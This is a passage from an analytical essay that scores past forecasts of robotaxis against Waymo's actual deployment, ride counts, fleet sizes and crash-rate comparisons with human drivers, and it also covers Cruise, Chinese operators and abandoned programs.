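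Brooks has a better argument from his own rides. He took about two dozen Waymo trips in San Francisco in 2025 and complains that the car chooses where to pick him up and rarely stops right at his house. His forecast was about service to arbitrary locations, and by his standard, which was what Uber and ordinary taxis do, Waymo was close in 2024 but not quite there. It would be very strange if the remaining gap of a few dozen yards took until 2032 to close, so his date was too pessimistic even if it has not strictly failed yet.

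Brooks also expected taxis with fixed stops to reach 50 cities four years before a taxi service could stop anywhere within a single city. Waymo instead offered nearly door-to-door service in a few cities before it had reached ten. Brooks judged very well how fast services would spread, but underestimated how good a service could become inside its boundaries.

### What industry executives told McKinsey

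Surveys show what people in the industry expected when no company's name was attached to their answers. The consultancy McKinsey has run three on automated driving. Its *What’s next for autonomous vehicles?* reports the 2021 answers of 75 executives from carmakers, suppliers, start-ups and software companies. *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* covers McKinsey's follow-up in the summer of 2023. The third, in January 2025, surveyed 91 decision-makers, 43 from the European Union, 35 from North America and 13 from Asia, according to Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly*.

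| What respondents expected | 2021 survey | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale | 2026 or later | 2029 or 2030 | 2030 |
| Driverless trucks in commercial use | 2026 or later | 2028 to 2031 | 2032 |
| Average slip since the previous survey | | Two to three years | One to two years |

Between 2021 and 2023 the executives' expected dates moved back by more than two years, so they expected a longer wait in 2023 than in 2021. Musk's date for a fully self-driving Tesla slipped more slowly, by about ten and a half months a year. But in 2021 the executives put robotaxis at scale at least five years away, while Musk nearly always said a fully self-driving Tesla was about one year away.

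The expected dates for robotaxis have since steadied. McKinsey's *Where to next?* gives 2030 as the executives' new answer and 2029 as their answer from 2023. The 2023 article said "by 2030", and if that wording is right, the date did not move. Either way, in January 2025 the executives expected robotaxis at scale in about five years, down from six or seven in 2023. This was the first survey round in which the expected wait got shorter.

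Expectations for privately owned cars did worse. In 2021 respondents thought Level 4 driving on highways would be possible in private cars by 2024 or 2025, but nobody sells such a car today. Between the last two surveys, the expected date for Level 4 private cars in cities slipped from 2030 to 2032. In 2023, 52% of respondents expected the mass market to move towards Level 3 or higher, but by 2025 only 39% did. The largest group in 2025, 49%, thought ordinary cars in 2035 would still centre on advanced Level 2 systems with a supervising driver.

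McKinsey's figures have weaknesses. "Large scale" is not defined by a number, and a forecast of "2026 or later" can hardly be wrong. The people who answered in 2025 may not be the same people as in 2021. In 2021, respondents from start-ups gave earlier dates than those from established companies, so a different mix would have changed the average. Still, all the revisions were in the same direction, which is hard to explain by differences in who answered.

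Some surveys of insiders gave dates that were too early, but an older one by the market researcher J.D. Power was close to right about robotaxis. Just Auto's *Forget private autonomous for 12 years* reports that the experts surveyed, from the car and technology industries, said robotaxis would not be ready for widespread public use until 2025 and private buyers would wait at least 12 years for a fully autonomous car. By the end of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis served five cities.

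### Forecasts for 2030

The newest forecasts are for dates that have not yet arrived, but they come with a starting value, so readers can already compare them with the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs a panel of 339 experts on AI from universities, companies and policy organizations, together with 60 superforecasters. In the panel's first survey, in 2025, the institute asked what share of American ride-hailing trips cars of Level 4 or above would provide in 2027 and 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert forecast for 2030 was 20%. Across all the survey's questions, the superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed little.

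Dan Mayland, one of the superforecasters and a co-author of the panel's paper, explained his reasoning in an interview with the institute (Reynolds, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). Forecasters were told that the share had been 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. Mayland concluded from a Goldman Sachs analysis and Waymo's own figures that the service was doubling every year. Doubling 0.27% three times gives 2.2%, his forecast for 2027, and doubling it six times gives 17.3%, his forecast for 2030.

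| | End of 2024 | 2027 | 2030 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.27% | 7.3% | 20% | Threefold to 2027, then about 40% |
| Mayland | 0.27% | 2.2% | 17.3% | Twofold throughout |

The two forecasts nearly agree about 2030 but differ by a factor of more than three about 2027. The experts' path is odd because growth starts fast and then slows sharply. Probably few of them worked out a growth rate, and many just named a number that felt right for each year. Mayland thought the experts were assuming that robotaxis would spread as fast as AI was improving. He compared AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to deploy city by city and deal with different regulations in turn. He said his numbers would be too low if the government was permissive and existing Teslas were suddenly converted into driverless taxis,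 and too high if an accident was followed by a regulatory backlash.

So far Mayland's forecast is closer. Waymo provided about 150,000 paid rides a week at the end of 2024 and now provides more than half a million. If the total number of ride-hailing trips has stayed about the same, Waymo's share is around 0.9%, and Tesla's much smaller service brings the total to roughly 1%. Mayland's doubling implies 1.1% for the end of 2026, and the experts' tripling implies 2.4%. To reach 7.3% next year, robotaxi rides would have to increase about sevenfold.

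The 2030 figures are still possible but would be hard to reach. By the same arithmetic, a fifth of American ride-hailing would be about 11 million trips a week, more than 20 times what Waymo provides now, so the service would have to more than double every year for four years. At 20 rides a day for each car, that would take about 80,000 cars. Goldman Sachs's own 2024 forecast, that Level 4 cars would make up about 2.5% of new car sales in 2030, is for sales rather than rides and would require many more cars. Americans buy around 16 million new vehicles a year, so the same share in the United States would mean about 400,000 Level 4 cars in a single year.

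The panel's experts expected too much of robotaxis in 2027, but in the same series of surveys they expected too little of AI in mathematics. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was a score of 75% in 2030, and models passed that score during 2026.

### Who expected too much

Christiano, the crowd in the Wharton tournament and the AI experts on the panel all expected driverless cars to arrive or spread faster than they did or look likely to, though Christiano and most of the others had nothing to sell. The McKinsey respondents had a stake in the industry, but nobody could raise a company's share price by giving an early date in a pooled survey, so they presumably believed their forecasts.

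These errors were much smaller than Musk's. Reaching ten cities took about 1.4 times as long as Christiano had thought would more likely than not be enough. If the executives' current date of 2030 holds, robotaxis at scale will have taken nine years from 2021 instead of five, or 1.8 times as long. Tesla's first driverless taxis took five times as long as Musk had said. Stating odds or answering in private seems to have removed the worst of the bias, but not all of it.

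The exceptions are mostly people who knew the field well. Brooks's date for ten cities was one year off, and he was too pessimistic about door-to-door service. The outcome favored the engineers who called Christiano's 50% crazy, although a single outcome can't show whether they should have said 30% or 3%. Mayland's is the closest of the newer forecasts, and it rests on little more than a measured growth rate and doubt that growth would be faster.

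## Driverless services in operation, 2017 to 2026

Waymo has provided most of the driverless rides that Americans have taken, so most of the dates used to check the forecasts come from its record. Several other companies came close to running similar services and then stopped, and Chinese operators had built services of comparable size by 2025.

### Waymo's slow start, 2017 to 2022

In the autumn of 2017, Waymo began driving minivans around Chandler with nobody at the wheel. In December 2018 it opened a paid taxi service, Waymo One, in about 100 square miles of the Phoenix suburbs. Only people from an earlier trial could use it, and nearly every car had a safety driver. By the end of 2019 some of these riders were getting cars with no employee inside. In early 2020 Waymo gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, at most about a tenth of them driverless. The service stopped for the pandemic and reopened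 in October 2020, when anyone in an area of about 50 square miles could hail a driverless car.

The first driverless service began in late 2019 if a service limited to invited riders counts, and in October 2020 if it doesn't. Johann Jungwirth of Volkswagen had forecast 2019, which was right by the first definition.

Waymo expanded next to San Francisco, where it carried selected riders with safety drivers from August 2021, gave its own staff driverless rides from March 2022, and opened the service to everyone in June 2024. Getting from the first cars without a driver to a service open to anyone took 27 months there, compared with 35 months in Phoenix. Waymo has moved much faster in newer cities, going from invited riders to everyone in about six months in Houston and six weeks in San Diego, though these figures leave out the earlier months when only employees could ride.

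### From two cities to fifteen

Waymo's ride totals for 2024 come from Quartz, and those for the spring of 2026 come from Sherwood News' *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. The totals for December 2025 and November 2026 come from Sacra, an investor-research firm. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Date | Where the public could ride | Service area (square miles) | Cars | Rides a week |
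|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Phoenix suburbs, invited riders only | about 100 | a few hundred | 1,000 to 2,000, few of them driverless |
| May 2023 | Phoenix; San Francisco for invited riders | – | – | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | Phoenix; San Francisco and Los Angeles for invited riders | 218 (in February) | – | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | Phoenix and San Francisco; Los Angeles for invited riders | – | about 700 | 100,000 |
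| May 2025 | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin | – | 1,500 | 250,000 |
| December 2025 | The same four and Atlanta | – | over 3,000 | 450,000 |
| March 2026 | Ten cities, five of them for invited riders | – | over 3,000 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | 15 metropolitan areas, two of them with a waiting list | about 1,900 | about 4,000 | more than 500,000 |

Waymo's weekly rides grew fivefold in the year to May 2024, fivefold again in the year to May 2025, and then doubled in about ten months. For the eight months since March 2026, Waymo has reported the same figure of half a million or more. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 15 million rides, more than three times the 2024 total. Half a million rides a week throughout 2026 would total 26 million, about 1.7 times the 2025 figure.

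Counts of the cities Waymo serves range from 13 to 15, mostly because some include cities with waiting lists. Compton gave 14 at the start of September. Waymo opened Las Vegas to a waiting list in mid-September, which made 15, and Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, found 15 on Waymo's own map at the end of October. Sacra still had 14 in November, and other reports that month had 13, which is the number of cities where anyone can hail a car. An older count is harder to explain. *Automated Ride Hailing* (2025), a December 2025 presentation from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, put driverless taxis in four major American cities, when Waymo alone was serving five.

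The size of each service matters more than the number of services. Herger (2026) published fleet sizes and service areas in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* and credits them to Waymo. The table adds the month when anyone could first hail a car.

| Metropolitan area | Open to anyone since | Cars, September 2026 | Square miles, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2020 | over 500 | 350 |
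| San Francisco Bay Area | June 2024 | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | November 2024 | over 900 | over 120 |
| Austin | March 2025 | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | June 2025 | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | April 2026 | over 200 | 100 |
| Orlando | April 2026 | over 50 | 60 |
| Nashville | June 2026 | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | August 2026 | 100 | 50 |
| Houston | August 2026 | over 50 | 50 |
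| San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa | October 2026 | dozens in each | 50 to 60 each |
| Denver | Waiting list | dozens | 60 |

About two thirds of the cars were in Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Houston, a city of more than two million people, had a little over 50. A forecast that ten cities would have driverless taxis came true in 2026, but in several of those cities a resident could go weeks without seeing one.

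The date the forecast came true is also debatable. Fintool, a financial research service, reported a one-day rollout around late February that took Waymo to ten cities, most of the new ones open only to invited riders. On August 20, Houston became the tenth area open to anyone. Leaving out Orlando as too small moves the date to October.

### What the California filings add

The quarterly reports that California requires from operators are the best check on how fast Waymo's service is growing, because the company chooses when to announce its national totals and usually rounds them. Hubbard, who writes about the industry, analyzed the figures for the third quarter of 2026 and found that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or roughly 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than in September 2025 but only 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April. July and August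 averaged about 288,000 a week, partly because Waymo had paused its freeway service.

Whether the quarter was a good one depends on the measure.

| California, third quarter of 2026 | Total | Change from the second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.08 million | −3% |
| All miles driven | 33.3 million | +18% |
| Miles with a passenger | about 17.3 million | about +5% |
| Share of miles with no passenger | 47.9% | up from 41.1% |

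The third row follows from the others. Passengers were aboard for 52.1% of 33.3 million miles, down from 58.9% of about 28.2 million in the second quarter. Hubbard suggests that Waymo had added cars faster than demand grew, that it was driving in new areas before opening them to customers, or that its cars were poorly distributed while freeway service was returning. The filings do not show which of these explanations is correct. Total mileage overstated the service's growth, because most of the extra miles were driven without passengers.

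The area in the filings also overstates where Waymo operated. It rose from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18 because the state had approved a much larger territory in August, most of which Waymo did not yet serve.

Waymo has not published a national total, but the state figures allow a rough estimate. California had about 57% of Waymo's cars in September. If cars elsewhere were as busy, the company gave about 630,000 rides a week that month. Cars in newly opened cities are probably less busy, so the true figure lies between 500,000 and 630,000. Herger's own estimate of four million a month is too high because it is based on 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area alone, which is close to the total for the whole state.

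Published totals of Waymo's driverless miles differ because they cover different periods. In February 2026, CleanTechnica's *$16 Billion for Waymo to Dominate the Robotaxi Market in the West* (2026) quoted Waymo on 127 million miles, while Sherwood News gives 171 million for the end of 2025. The smaller number covers only the miles through September 2025 that Waymo had included in its safety analysis. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) links to a total of 271 million through June 2026. Waymo's cars therefore drove about 44 million miles in the last quarter of 2025 and about 50 million in each of the next two, matching the quarterly figure in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, Waymo would have passed 300 million around the end of August, two months before Fraga (2026) reported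 the milestone in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*.

### The target of a million rides a week

In February 2026 Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said on Bloomberg Television that the company would provide more than a million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal. Waymo was then providing more than 400,000 a week. With less than four weeks left in the year, its published figure is about half the target.

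Waymo does not have enough cars to reach the target of a million rides a week. In California each car gives about 24 rides a day. If all 4,000 cars did the same, they would give about 670,000 rides a week, and a million would take nearly 6,000 cars. Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would have been enough. The forecasting company FutureSearch expects Alphabet to announce about 650,000 weekly rides in its fourth-quarter results, and thinks there is a one in ten chance of a figure below 510,000.

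Mawakana's forecast is useful to score because she had the best data in the industry, was looking less than eleven months ahead, and was forecasting a service that already worked. Her target of two and a half times the current number of rides was too high by between a third and a half, though it had looked modest after a year in which Waymo's annual rides more than tripled.

Waymo also said in February that it was preparing for ride-hailing in more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo. It has since opened in nine of them, all in the United States. It did not promise to launch in every city that year, but service in Tokyo is now due in 2027.

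### Cruise, Waymo's closest rival

In mid-2023, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, could reasonably have seemed ahead of Waymo. In June 2022 it had won permission, before Waymo did, to charge for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco, and by the end of that year it had added Phoenix and Austin. In August 2023, when California allowed both companies to charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour, Cruise was running about 300 cars there at night and 100 by day.

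Cruise's service ended within three months. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended the company's permits on October 24, partly because officials believed Cruise had withheld information about the crash, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere two days later. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

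Cruise had planned a commercial launch at scale for 2019. Its first paid driverless rides came two and a half years after that deadline, and the service lasted 16 months. General Motors had told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. That forecast failed for reasons that had little to do with the pace of the technology, since Waymo, with similar cars on the same streets, increased its rides about ninefold between May 2024 and the end of 2025.

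### Zoox and the Chinese operators

Zoox opened a free driverless service around the Las Vegas Strip in September 2025 and began carrying invited riders in San Francisco two months later. In the spring of 2026, InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that Zoox was expanding both service areas and would start testing in Austin and Miami. Tesla's service, which began running without monitors in 2026, is larger than Zoox's but much smaller than Waymo's.

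China is the only other country with driverless taxi services on anything like Waymo's scale. Baidu, the search company, received permission to run paid rides with no staff in the car in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, almost two years after Waymo opened near Phoenix. Pony.ai and WeRide, two specialist developers, followed.

| Operator | Cars | Rides | Driverless service for the public |
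|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | over 3,000 | 450,000 a week | Five American cities |
| Baidu | over 1,000 | 3.1 million in the third quarter, with a peak above 250,000 a week in October | Wuhan and several other Chinese cities |
| Pony.ai | 961 | – | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen |
| WeRide | about 750 | – | Parts of Chinese cities; Abu Dhabi |

Baidu counted 22 cities at the time, but that included places where it was only testing or still had staff in the cars, so the number is not comparable with Waymo's. Pony.ai planned to have more than 3,000 cars by the end of 2026.

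Including China, the world total at the end of 2025 was somewhat more than 700,000 driverless rides a week and roughly 6,000 cars. Counting China would bring a worldwide forecast closer to the actual total by a factor of less than two, which makes almost no difference to forecasts of millions of vehicles.

### Programs that their owners sold or closed

Uber, Lyft, Ford, Volkswagen, Apple and General Motors all paid for driverless car programs and then gave them up.

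| Program | How it ended | Furthest stage it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Sold to the developer Aurora in December 2020; Uber invested $400 million in the buyer | Rides for the public with safety drivers |
| Lyft's in-house unit | Sold to a Toyota subsidiary in April 2021 for $550 million | Test rides for employees with safety drivers |
| Argo AI, backed by Ford and Volkswagen | Closed in October 2022; Ford wrote off $2.7 billion | Tests with no safety driver in Miami and Austin |
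| Apple's car | Canceled in February 2024 after about ten years | Test cars with safety drivers |
| Cruise | General Motors ended funding in December 2024 | Paid driverless rides in several cities |

Argo removed the safety drivers from some of its cars in May 2022 and closed five months later. Ford, an investor in Argo, had promised a Level 4 taxi for 2021, but its managers decided that a profitable driverless business was too far off to keep funding. Waymo had removed the safety drivers from some of its cars in 2017. It then took three years to open to the public in one suburb and almost four more to reach 100,000 rides a week.

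These closures are good evidence that the companies' own forecasts were wrong, but much weaker evidence about driverless cars in general. Apple canceled its car three months before Waymo reached 50,000 rides a week. Someone who watched program after program close from 2020 to 2023 might have concluded that the technology did not work, just before its fastest growth. Uber and Lyft have since returned, selling rides in other companies' cars. Riders in Austin and Atlanta get Waymo's cars through Uber's app, and riders in Nashville can use Lyft's.

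### Share of ride-hailing and of all driving

Americans take roughly 55 million ride-hailing trips each week. Waymo's share is 0.9% if it gives 500,000 rides a week and 1.1% if it gives 630,000.

Waymo's share of ride-hailing trips is much higher in a few places than it is nationally. Its three Californian areas have about 5.7 million residents and provided 357,000 rides a week in September, or one for every 16 residents. Across the country, people take about one ride-hailing trip a week for every six residents. If people in those areas used ride-hailing at the national rate, Waymo would have nearly two fifths of their trips. People in dense cities use ride-hailing much more, so the real share must be lower, but it is certainly many times the national figure.

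*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company intends to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, up from 4,000, and will pay for some of the new cars with $5 billion that it borrowed in October. At 20 rides a day each, 20,000 cars would provide 2.8 million rides a week, or about 5% of American ride-hailing. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected robotaxis to provide 7.3% of trips in 2027, and the superforecaster Dan Mayland expected 2.2%. Even if Waymo meets its plan, its average share for 2027 would be nearer to Mayland's number, because most of the cars would be added during the year.

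Driverless cars account for a very small share of all driving. Waymo's 50 million miles a quarter come to about 550,000 a day, compared with almost nine billion driven nationwide. That is 0.006%, or one mile in about 16,000. If the Californian share of empty miles holds elsewhere, driverless cars carry a passenger for only about one in every 31,000 miles driven nationwide. Human taxi and ride-hailing drivers also cover many miles without a passenger, but private cars, which do most of the driving, always carry at least a driver.

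### How late each kind of target was

The table compares what was deployed with the main forecasts of three developments: a first public service, services in many cities, and driverless cars taking over much human driving. Industry-wide forecasts of a first service are interpreted generously, as predictions that the public would be able to ride in a driverless car somewhere.

| Target | Forecast | Date given | Outcome | Delay |
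|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public service | Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | 2017 | October 2020 | Almost three years |
| First public service | Johann Jungwirth of Volkswagen | 2019 | October 2020 | Ten months |
| First public service | Mark Fields of Ford, 2015 | 2020 | October 2020 | Several months |
| First public service | Jensen Huang of Nvidia, 2017 | October 2021 | October 2020 | A year early |
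| First public service | Justin Rattner of Intel, 2012 | 2022 | October 2020 | Two years early |
| Ten American cities | Paul Christiano's even bet, 2016 | July 2023 | Between February and October 2026 | 2.6 to 3.3 years |
| A fleet of 20,000 Jaguars | Waymo, 2018 | About 2022 at the latest | About 4,000 cars of all kinds | At least five years |
| Most rides on Lyft | John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | 2021 | About 1% of American ride-hailing | Five years so far |

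Three of the five forecasts of a first service were within about a year of the event, and the middle one was only several months too early. This is a good record for predictions made three to eight years ahead, but it depends heavily on counting a service in 50 square miles of Arizona suburb as the event. If the forecasters meant a service open to anyone in the center of a large city, all five were too early, because Waymo first offered that in San Francisco in June 2024. Rattner's forecast was then about a year and a half early, the middle one about four years, and Brin's six and a half.

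Driverless services reached ten cities about three years after Christiano's date, but his error was no larger than Brin's relative to the time each had allowed. Christiano's forecast took about 1.4 times as long as he expected, and Brin's took about one and a half times as long, eight years instead of a little over five. No carmaker gave a date for reaching ten cities, though several promises required it. Zimmer's promise to move most of Lyft's rides into driverless cars by 2021, for example, would have required serving far more than ten.

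Waymo planned in 2018 for 20,000 cars, each giving 50 trips a day. Its fleet is now a fifth of that size, and its busiest cars give about half that many trips. If Waymo has 20,000 cars at the end of 2027, it will have reached the planned fleet size at least five years late.

Driverless cars have not yet replaced human drivers, so the delay can only be estimated. If they provide 1% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2026 and that share doubles every year, which is faster than Waymo's growth this year, they would pass half of those trips in the middle of 2032. Zimmer predicted that this change would happen on Lyft's network within five and a quarter years. Under these assumptions it would have taken almost 16, three times as long.

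Ride-hailing is only a small part of driving. Driverless cars account for 0.006% of miles, and that share would have to grow about elevenfold every year for four years to reach the 95% that RethinkX forecast for 2030.

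## How safe the deployed cars have been

Waymo's cars drive a tiny share of American miles, but they have driven enough to be compared with human drivers. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. At the recent pace, the total would now be around 350 million. Through June, the cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than average human drivers would have had driving the same distance in the same places. Researchers outside the company have also found much lower crash rates.

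Within its service areas, Waymo operates the kind of car that forecasters described in the 2010s, one that needs no driver and crashes less often than people do. No other operator has published enough mileage to support the same claim about its cars.

### How the comparison works

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. Waymo supplies its own mileage, and its crashes come from reports that every operator must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human rate, called the benchmark, comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same counties.

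The crash records for driverless cars and human drivers cover different events. Until June 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage. Human drivers generally have to report only injuries and damage above a threshold, often $1,000. Waymo therefore concentrates on three outcomes that both sets of records capture fairly well: any injury, an airbag deployment, and a serious injury or death. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that drivers don't report.

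Waymo leaves freeways out of its human-driver benchmark and weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, because people crash more in dense districts. The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi operator counts one crashed vehicle each time one of its cars is in a collision, so if it compared its rate with the 1.9 figure, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous.

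A low crash count can also be due to luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well, and the range is wide when there are few crashes. The counts below come from the rates and differences Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated as if the benchmark were exact.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
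|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) had applied the same method to 56.7 million miles and found significantly fewer crashes for all three outcomes. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (interval 87% to 99%). The reduction is also 96% in the newer data, which cover almost five times the distance. Waymo does least well on rear-end collisions, which now make up almost half of its injury crashes. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against an expected 169.

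### Checks by outsiders

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS, the insurers' research institute, made the most independent check in *Rise of the machines*. They started with all 1,692 crash reports that operators filed from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, with a human driving, or without a real crash. They then read the narratives of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

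Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate in Austin, based on two crashes, and its rate of crashes with cyclists was also slightly higher, based on three. Both counts are too small to support a conclusion.

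How safe Waymo's cars look depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. The rest probably comes mainly from geography, since the IIHS benchmark used by Teoh and colleagues includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's is weighted towards the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's weighting makes the comparison closer to like-for-like, but it also makes its cars look safer.

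A rough comparison that favors human drivers sets Waymo's own injury rates, which include every alleged injury, against the lower IIHS benchmarks. Waymo's rates are still 47% lower in San Francisco, 50% in Los Angeles, 58% in Phoenix and 63% in Austin. The periods don't match, but the comparison suggests that the choice of benchmark changes the size of Waymo's advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

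Insurance claims do not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the comparison found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population. Compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The Swiss Re study agrees with the crash data, but it is less independent than the IIHS work because Waymo took part in it.

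*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the types of crash driverless cars have with those in a national sample of police-reported crashes. This method needs no mileage data, but it doesn't measure how often the cars crash. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up less than half their share in the national sample, as did single-vehicle crashes, at least in most analyses of the data. In serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human drivers.

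Jang also found a weakness in the crash narratives, which operators write themselves and which the IIHS researchers used to judge who had hit whom. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model reading only the narratives agreed in only seven of them. Human readers may do better. Jang's ratio of one to eight comes from the contact data, so the finding that other drivers usually hit the robotaxis does not depend on the operators' wording.

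### Deaths and the 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo had almost reached that distance by June and has since passed it, but its cars have been in at least one fatal crash. According to humanoidliability.pages.dev, a website about liability for automated machines, a Tesla traveling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, and killed a man. The Waymo was not at fault, but crash comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, for human drivers as well.

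The RAND figure counts each death once across all traffic, while the newer studies count vehicles involved in fatal crashes, which gives a different rate. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

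Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It counts three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless a case is still waiting for a police report.

| Fatal crashes involving Waymo to June 2026 | Chance of so few if its cars were as deadly as human drivers |
|---|---|
| One | about 2% |
| Two | about 6% |
| Three | about 15% |

With one fatal crash, the evidence that Waymo's cars are less often in fatal crashes would already be fairly strong. With three, it would only be suggestive. The benchmark is approximate because it covers whole urban areas, not just the streets Waymo uses. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its fleet now drives about as many miles each quarter as human drivers do per fatal crash, so the evidence should become clearer within a year or two.

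Waymo also cites a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is useful evidence about familiar kinds of fatal crash, but it cannot reveal a kind that only a driverless car would cause.

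### Objections to the figures

Waymo analyzes its own safety record, and the IIHS study also relies on Waymo's mileage figures. But hiding an injury crash would violate a federal order, and outsiders can download the crash list and repeat the calculation. The mileage is also consistent with Waymo's filings in California, which show 56% of the national total for the second quarter of 2026, close to the state's share of the cars. Because both sets of figures come from Waymo, comparing the two is more likely to reveal a careless error than a deliberate one.

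The allowance for unreported human crashes is a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. Without the allowance, the reduction in injury crashes is about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons do not include this allowance.

A better objection is that robotaxis sometimes drive empty, with nobody inside to hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes compared, against 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This supports the claim that the cars have fewer severe crashes, but the reduction in injuries would still be smaller if the cars carried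 passengers on every mile.

Waymo operates in places with little or no snow and can suspend service in bad weather, as it did in Atlanta when its cars had trouble with floods (Claims Journal, 2026), while human crashes in the same storm stay in the benchmark. The effect is probably small, because only about 5% of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened on wet roads, and removing all of them would barely change a 68% reduction. Speed may matter more. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. No data exist on either group's mileage by speed limit, so nobody can yet say how much of the advantage comes from slower streets.

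The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. Waymo has no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers to compare itself with, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The comparison with newer cars accounts for better equipment but not better drivers. Beating the average reduces injuries if robotaxis replace typical driving, but it is a weaker achievement if they replace careful professionals.

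The crash figures measure the service as it runs, including help from remote staff, so they do not show how the software would perform alone. Waymo cites an outside audit of its remote assistance program, but without a published rate of requests for assistance, outsiders cannot estimate how many crashes the staff prevent.

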